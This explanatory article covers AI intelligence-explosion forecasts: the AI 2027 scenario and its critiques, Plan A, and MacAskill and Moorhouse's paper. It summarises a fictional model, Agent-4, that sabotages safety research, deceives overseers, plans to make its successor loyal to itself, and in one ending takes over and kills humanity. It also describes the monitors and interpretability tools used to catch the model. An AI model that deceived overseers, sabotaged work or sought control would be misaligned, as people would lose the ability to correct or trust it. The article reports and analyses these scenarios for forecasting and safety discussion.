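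Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work at OpenAI. In a shorter scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw step-by-step reasoning by models, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it livelier. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team knew of no good scenario that followed events through to an ending. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

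Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks. Vice President JD Vance was among the readers, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The company in the story is called OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, because it hopes faster research will keep it ahead. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, but leaves out gains from buying more chips.

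| Date in the story | Model | Progress multiplier | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | People, with AI as a fast but scatterbrained assistant |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | People, each managing a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI writes all the code, people choose the experiments |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Mostly AI, with advice from the best human researchers |
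| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | AI that outperforms every human researcher |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the amount of work the AIs do. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of progress only quadruples, because experiments still take time on a limited number of chips and people still decide which ones to run. *AI 2027* gives a lot of weight to the shortage of chips, which was Aschenbrenner's main worry too, and still arrives at an intelligence explosion.

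A multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole progress only about five times faster, because about half of past progress came from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate in the story. At a high multiplier, AI can also run out of things to discover. Suppose that human researchers would have halved the cost of training a certain model every year for five to ten years before reaching a limit. With a multiplier of 100, AI would reach that limit in 18 to 37 days.

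Agent-3's abilities come from two imagined breakthroughs. One is training a model on its own best work. The model spends a long time on a problem, OpenBrain keeps the best results and trains a new model to reach them directly, and the cycle repeats. This is close to the AlphaGo approach that Aschenbrenner hoped to extend to language models. He had left open how to judge work that has no clear win or loss, and AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain has solved this by early 2027.

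The other breakthrough lets models think without words. Models in 2025 reasoned by writing text for themselves, and each token carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes its internal numbers back to itself, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much, but people can no longer read its reasoning. As far as the authors knew, no leading company had put this into its best models. AI 2027 says the story would be "more optimistic" if AI still reasoned in readable English when it took over research.

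In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept secret. Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. China now has the model but only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so its national project, DeepCent, moves at half OpenBrain's pace. By late summer, DeepCent is two months behind. Aschenbrenner had warned that a two-month lead would be too short for a safety pause, and that is the lead OpenBrain has when its safety team finds out what is wrong with Agent-4.

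### Two endings

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's written specification for how its models should behave includes honesty. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few areas with checkable answers, it rewards work that looks honest whether or not it is. As a result, Agent-4 cares about research results and treats the rest of the specification as an annoyance. It plans to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

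Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also detect a surprising number of thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, but the safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, while the company's leaders worry about DeepCent. In October, a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to make that change.

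In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a superintelligent successor that serves its own ends. The successor wins the trust of politicians and generals by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese superintelligences, both misaligned, later agree to replace themselves with a single system, under cover of a peace treaty. In 2030 that system releases biological weapons and kills nearly everyone.

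In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes the other way. Outside experts join the project, question isolated copies of Agent-4 until their lies contradict each other, and shut it down. OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English. The first of these makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead. The government restores that lead by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' chips. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the other ending. It does what its makers want, and a small committee of executives and officials controls it.

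The authors found the race ending more plausible and wrote the other one afterwards to show how people might stay in control. They recommend neither. They wrote that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than after it, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. A story with this many steps is very unlikely to come true in every detail, but its intelligence explosion depends only on when AI can do all of the coding at an AI company and how quickly everything else follows, not on the theft or the committee's vote.

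### When would AI do all the coding?

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the superhuman coder, Agent-3 in the story, would arrive. They defined this milestone as a company being able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Their simpler method extends a trend that METR, the testing organization, had just published. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate came from only a few models.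 Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, because real work is messier than METR's tasks and the best engineers are faster than the people METR timed. With Jurkovic's figure, the calculation goes roughly like this:

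1. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours, or 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes. Getting there takes ten doublings.
2. At 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months, which leads to December 2028.
3. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take only 29 months, which leads to August 2027.

Reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold takes about 16 doublings, which would end in spring 2031 at a steady pace or spring 2028 at an accelerating one. Both forecasters considered these two paces about equally likely and gave a 10% chance to a slowing one. They added a few months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public sees, and accounted for AI speeding up the research along the way. Both arrived at a median of 2027.

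Their other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR also gave to people. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to match the best people on it in about 2026. They then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI would need to close the gaps between these tasks and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests of its code. Lifland's central estimates for all the gaps add up to about 42 months, and Jurkovic's to about 33. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the supplement, arrived at about 75 months. They allowed 18 months for working without ready-made feedback, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three.

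| Median year for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending METR's trend | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench and the remaining gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row allows for things outside the models, such as wars and recessions. It shows that the forecasters themselves expected the superhuman coder to arrive later than it does in the story. Alexander disclosed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing the date would have been annoying.

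Kokotajlo later explained that the team had set AGI in 2027 because that was his median at the time, based on general arguments and a very crude version of the RE-Bench method. They developed the models alongside the story and put perhaps 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario. The models are therefore better understood as a fairly quick check on his judgement than as the source of the date.

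### From the first coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) took a superhuman coder in March 2027 as given and asked how long the remaining steps would take. They assumed a fixed amount of computing power for training, so all progress had to come from better software. For each step, they estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI help, allowing for diminishing returns, and divided that time by a progress multiplier that rises as the AI improves.

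| Milestone | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

To become a researcher, the coder needs what AI 2027 calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have it. Otherwise, they estimated, people would need around four years to build new training exercises, find the computing power for them or solve a real scientific problem.

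The multiplier is only 5 at the start of this step because, although the coder makes programming about 100 times faster, experiments take as long as before and people still have to discuss them. It reaches 25 by the end, when AI can do the whole job. If it rises smoothly in between, four years of human work take about five months. The 15% chance of no delay lowers the median to about four months, so the superhuman researcher arrives in July 2027, compared with August in the story.

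The later steps are much harder to estimate. The authors' 80% range for how long people would take to complete the last one without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, but the range extended from June 2027 to after 2100. The multipliers are also educated guesses. The multiplier of 25, for example, comes mostly from asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025 the authors added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

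In this model, whether Good's series of improvements continues depends on the estimates of human time and the multipliers. They show what a fast takeoff would look like if the guesses are about right, but they can't show that returns to research will hold up.

### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal read the timelines model's code and published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the accelerating version of METR's trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, so the model reaches any threshold by then, whether a month and a half or 1,200 years.

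For the same reason, the data have little influence on this version of the forecast. If the best model of early 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the steady trend would reach Jurkovic's threshold more than two years later, but the accelerating trend would reach it only about seven months later.

METR's data do not settle which curve is right. titotal compared two accelerating curves that fitted the data closely and had the same number of adjustable parameters. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also complained that the model took the starting horizon as exact, that the authors had hardly tested the model against past data, and that the write-up misdescribed the code in places. In titotal's view, the wide attention AI 2027 received made these problems worse, because the charts gave readers the impression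 of rigorous research.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, and kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In a fuller answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the errors made the model bad. They had reasons to expect the trend to accelerate. It had already sped up in 2024, and a person who can manage a one-month project usually finds a two-month project only slightly harder. If AI learns to plan in general, task length may stop mattering.

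That is a good argument for some acceleration at some point. It doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and with Lifland's threshold those details make the difference between 2028 and 2031. titotal was right that this model gave readers who doubted a near-term intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds. But the critique dealt only with the timelines, not the takeoff forecast. It also did not show that 2027 was impossible, and anyone who preferred a slower curve would also have needed to defend that choice.

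In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction for another error in the model, which has to estimate how much AI is already speeding up research while it is still improving. Halfway through the progression from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the multiplier was meant to be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. According to the correction, this made the median date about nine months too early.

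### How the dates moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. His median moved to 2029 with the method that extends METR's trend and to 2030 with the RE-Bench method. On December 31 the team replaced both models with a new one, the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation at least three years later than the old model had. The new model also has a more practical milestone, the automated coder, which AI reaches when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

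The forecast date still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. A forum reader who set the new model to a steady trend instead of an accelerating one got 2042 as the date for an automated coder.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. People who had made fun of the team for pushing its dates back did not expect it to bring them forward again. A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move dates both earlier and later, even if this can look like indecision, and the team had announced in advance that it would.

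In the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and a change of method. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead no longer trusted time horizons as their main guide, because they could not say which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does, and because experts disagreed strongly about the acceleration. They now prefer to look at how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

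Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. Estimates of the present speedup vary, and Kokotajlo considered values as low as 1.04 possible. But the calculation doesn't depend on an infinite horizon or a threshold somewhere between a month and 1,200 years. Kokotajlo got almost the same answer by extrapolating from AI company revenue. He chose the inputs for all the methods himself, but did so before working out the results.

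The team also compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*. The authors were pleased with the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation". They considered the mid-2026 section less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI companies into a national project. They had also set the story's research speedup too high from the beginning. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

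Lifland drew a different lesson from the comparison. In April 2025 the old model had given him a date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he had moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he still added time to the new model's results, though less than before. The new model also accounts for a company having to retrain its AI before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

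### A plan to prevent it

AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes how governments could avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. In its timeline, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The American government makes wise decisions throughout, because the authors wanted to show the best course available. Everyone else, including China, behaves as the authors would expect in reality.

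Plan A tries to answer Aschenbrenner's objection to such treaties by making cheating slow and visible. Alexander explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy power use, and the team estimates that they would find 98.5%. All of these would go to licensed sites where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing. A country could still hide the remaining 1.5%, but the team calculates that it would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion with so few chips.

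Under the deal, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant people. These systems work in closed data centres under constant monitoring because some may be misaligned. They spend the following years on medicine, the economy and, above all, making superintelligence safe. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the deal includes a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI without such a deal.

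The authors do not want to wait much longer than 2040. Treaties tend to break down, as the nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran did, and better technology would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on a few hidden machines.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is also about the risk of a breakdown. If the deal collapses after some years, the race to superintelligence will be much faster than if nobody had signed it. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. Someone almost certain that it would have ended in extinction would see little added harm in a faster race. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the failed deal could cause the explosion it was meant to stop.

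Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's AI chips, though it would lose its own by doing so. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, calls a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated danger than secret projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by another critic, objects that the plan explains at length how the two governments would watch and threaten each other but has no procedure for making joint decisions.

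## Could a century of progress fit into a decade?

Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team mainly asked how quickly AI would become superintelligent and who would control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is about what would happen to the rest of science and technology. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse wrote it for Forethought in March 2025. They argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten, and that people should start preparing well before it does.

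### The twentieth century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

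If a century of progress happened in a decade, people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. If they sped up along with everything else, history would take the same course in less time. Instead, it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different decision with "far more risks".

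Institutions also add delays. In 2020, US regulators held their key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If events moved ten times as fast, as much would happen during a month's wait as happens in ten months now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but officials would still have to read the advice, trust it and act on it.

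### How the calculation works

The amount of research that people do worldwide grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers who could do the same work remotely. It can grow much faster because of two trends:

- **Cheaper models.** Developers were increasing the computing power of the largest training runs 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grew more than tenfold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about as fast. In late 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents.
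- **More chips.** The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year.

Together, these trends would multiply the number of equally good AI researchers that companies could run by 25 every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth, dividing a 2,400% annual increase by a 4% one. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI research effort would double every two to three months and human effort every 18 years. Either way, AI would be doing nearly all research within a couple of years of matching total human effort.

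They call that point parity, and their decade begins soon after it. In 2025 they thought AI would probably get there within twenty years, and quite possibly within ten. They give two cases for the decade that follows:

| Yearly growth | Early 2025 | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5-fold | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
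| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 25-fold or more | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total growth in AI effort over ten years | – | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off self-sustaining progress in its own software. (One passage in the paper gives the total for this case as ten billion, but the table and the calculation use ten million.)

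More research does not bring a proportional increase in progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponents come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on US data since 1930. From this, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research a tenfold speedup needs:

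1. At present, 4% more research effort each year keeps technology growing by 1.25% a year. Over a century, that raises its level about 3.5-fold.
2. Because of duplicated work, making progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times as much effort.
3. Researchers then use up the easy ideas ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that is another factor of 29.
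4. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 620.

If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year to fit a century of progress into a decade, an increase of about 1,000-fold. In the conservative case, the increase is 10,000 times larger. Because of diminishing returns, the extra effort only roughly triples the progress, to a little over 300 years' worth in ten years.

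That leaves a lot of room for error, which matters because two of the calculation's assumptions are uncertain. According to one of the paper's footnotes, halving the cost of running a language model may take a fourfold gain in training efficiency rather than a twofold one. This would cut the conservative total from ten million to about 100,000, which is still more than enough. The calculation also assumes that algorithms will keep improving at close to their recent pace for ten years after training runs stop growing. This is more doubtful, because past improvements came while training runs were rapidly getting larger. If algorithms stopped improving, additional chips alone would give a 1,000-fold increase, just about enough for a century of progress in a decade, but with no margin for other obstacles.

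### Experiments, factories and trials

The calculation so far counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, and more thinking doesn't shorten a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 70% and physical work and equipment 30%, because about 70% of research spending goes on labour. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires 10,000 times more thinking instead of 1,000 times, which is still far less than the increase in the conservative case.

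But this version of the model assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a stricter assumption in another footnote, for which they thank the economist Phil Trammell. There, AI researchers first do whatever they can in parallel, until most of what remains is waiting for experiments that must run in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

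The paper's estimate falls short of a century of progress in a decade, because progress becomes 13 times as fast only at the end of the decade. The average over the ten years is about seven times, or about seventy years of progress. That would still be extraordinary, but the headline claim depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and the paper gives examples of this but no measurement.

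MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields do not limit progress in all the others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to make up for a standstill in particle physics or medicine. Even in laboratory sciences, AI could reanalyse old data, run simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the best experiments. These are good reasons to expect a large speedup. However, a century of progress made up mostly of mathematics and software would be very different from the last century, which produced jets, vaccines and nuclear weapons. Many of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse also come from physical technologies that someone would have to build.

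MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to do much of the building. Today, a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could replace those people, factories could produce more robots and factories with hardly any human labour. They call this an industrial explosion. Power plants and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. If an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories do so while the rest make other goods, their number doubles every two and a half years, or grows 16-fold in a decade.

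Robots could multiply faster. One that costs $100,000 and works around the clock might replace $250,000 of labour a year, which would pay for a second robot in less than six months. This assumes the robot is as skilful as a person, but MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the general-purpose robots of 2025 were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect industrial growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first good robots.

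### The grand challenges

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* groups its "grand challenges" under ten headings. These are developments that could make the future much better or worse depending on how people handle them. AI takeover is the first, but MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it only briefly because others have covered it at length. Most of the rest would be problems even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

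New weapons are the most familiar danger. Engineered viruses could be deadlier than any natural disease, and a much larger industrial base could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. Drones the size of insects could carry poison or explosives, and a large aircraft hangar could hold one for every person on Earth.

AI could also make dictatorships more secure. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, but an automated army and bureaucracy would do neither. For the same reason, a small group inside a democracy, or even an AI company, might be able to seize power without many helpers.

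The danger in space is that a country or company with a short technological lead could claim all the resources there first and come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the Solar System could grow far larger than all industry on Earth.

Digital minds raise a different problem, because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Companies have a commercial incentive to make AI companions seem to have feelings and to train AI workers to deny having any. If some systems do deserve rights, laws written for humans will not fit them well. For example, if each copy of an AI had a vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would have the most power.

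MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of this can be left to an aligned superintelligence, which would presumably handle it better than people can. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find, and they think nanotechnology will probably come late enough that work on it can wait. But a group could seize power with AI well short of superintelligence, and any superintelligence that came later would then work for that group. They also expected countries to reach major new agreements on space law around 2027. The last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the new rules might still apply during an intelligence explosion.

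Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share and would have little reason to keep an earlier promise to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, and hope that AI could help.

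Their proposals for the present are mostly modest:

- Governments should let officials who do sensitive work use the best AI models, and developers should build AI tools for forecasting and checking facts.
- Companies should decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.
- Countries should restrict claims to resources in space, and require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System.
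- Researchers should work out which rights digital minds might need.
- Everyone should agree on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it might help to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If people find more of the better algorithms now, AI will have fewer left to find later, and the fastest phase will be less extreme. But an earlier start would leave less time for everything else on the list.

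### Fast invention, slow adoption

Even if the discoveries came that fast, people would still have to put them to use. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. Developers first have to turn a new method into a reliable product. Then people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. AEI, a Washington think tank, says this commonly takes two or three decades because companies have to find new ways to organize their work.

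Early figures on AI fit that pattern. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40% of US adults reportedly used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He also argued that slow adoption holds back invention, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from real work, just as self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, which took decades.

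Kapoor and Narayanan do not think self-improving AI would remove these obstacles. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that most of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

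Their objection is a serious problem for the claim about a century of progress. The model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use measures technology by productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. An invention that nobody uses doesn't raise productivity. If adoption takes twenty years, AI might make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade without producing a century's worth of economic change.

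Slow adoption is much less of an answer to the grand challenges, because one determined user is enough to cause many of them. A dictator can order an automated army long before hospitals have changed how they treat patients. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted part of this in May 2026, when they wrote that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. They want society to become more resilient to such attacks, but they oppose drastic restrictions on AI companies. Slow adoption could therefore make matters worse by delaying the benefits of AI more than the dangers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

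An intelligence explosion within AI research alone would avoid most of these delays, because it needs no drug trials, new factories or customers. Forethought examines that possibility separately in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give it roughly even odds. The wider explosion they describe could happen without it, since their conservative case leaves it out. That wider explosion would affect every field of technology, but it would also depend on the physical world.

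The narrower explosion could come first, with few signs of the wider one until late. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, suggested that companies might use their AI almost entirely to build better AI for a few years. Outsiders would notice little, and then have to deal with very capable systems all at once. Narayanan expected the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. But he agreed that he would substantially change his mind if there were evidence that AI companies were rapidly letting their own systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

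## What have AI company leaders said about automating AI research?

Narayanan wanted evidence from inside the AI companies, but they published little of it until 2026. The public had to rely mainly on statements by the companies' leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Some of these statements are aims, and others are observations, forecasts or warnings, though people often quote them as if they were all the same claim.

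| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | AI will probably help build better AI, with less effect than people imagine | Forecast |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI that helps make smarter AI could turn a short American lead into a lasting one | Forecast |
| June 2025 | Altman | Takeoff has started, with a "larval" form of self-improvement | Observation |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Meta's AI systems have begun to improve themselves | Observation |
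| October 2025 | Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | An AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028 | Aim |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | Humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity" | Observation, partly meant as a warning |
| July 2026 | Altman and Musk | The singularity has begun | Observation |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | No company can responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer | Warning |

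### Amodei's footnote

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what AI might do for the world if everything went well. He imagined millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026. But he rejected the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days, because the models would still have to wait for cells to grow and hardware to arrive.

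Amodei addressed recursive self-improvement only in a footnote, where he wrote that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine". He argued that intelligence has diminishing returns once something else limits progress. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so being smarter would not help them much.

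Most of Amodei's examples of obstacles come from biology and physics. AI research has fewer such obstacles because its experiments run on computers, and he doesn't specify in the footnote what would slow it down. Even in biology, he expected AI to speed up the most important discoveries at least tenfold. His forecast in the footnote has a plausible reason behind it, but he doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

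Three months later, Amodei used the same idea in a policy argument, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1, and some people concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed. Amodei disagreed. He guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.68 times his team had published in 2020. Companies put the savings into smarter models instead of spending less, so he still expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

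If China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI at first. Amodei saw "at least the possibility" that this lead would last, because AI can eventually help make smarter AI. This is a cautious version of Aschenbrenner's national security argument. It is consistent with the footnote, since even a modest speedup might keep a country ahead of one with far fewer chips. But more powerful feedback would make the policy argument stronger, and here too Amodei did not estimate how powerful the feedback would be.

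### "Larval" self-improvement

*Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*, a 2024 forum post, collects some of Altman's earlier statements on the subject. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called recursive self-improvement "a powerful force" and warned that progress might seem slow and then suddenly "go vertical". He suggested that regulators could require a human to step in before each new round of self-improvement. Nate Silver's 2024 book *On the Edge* reports that Altman called AI that improves itself "really scary" and said that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. The post reports finding no other statement like this from the company and suggests that there may have been a misunderstanding.

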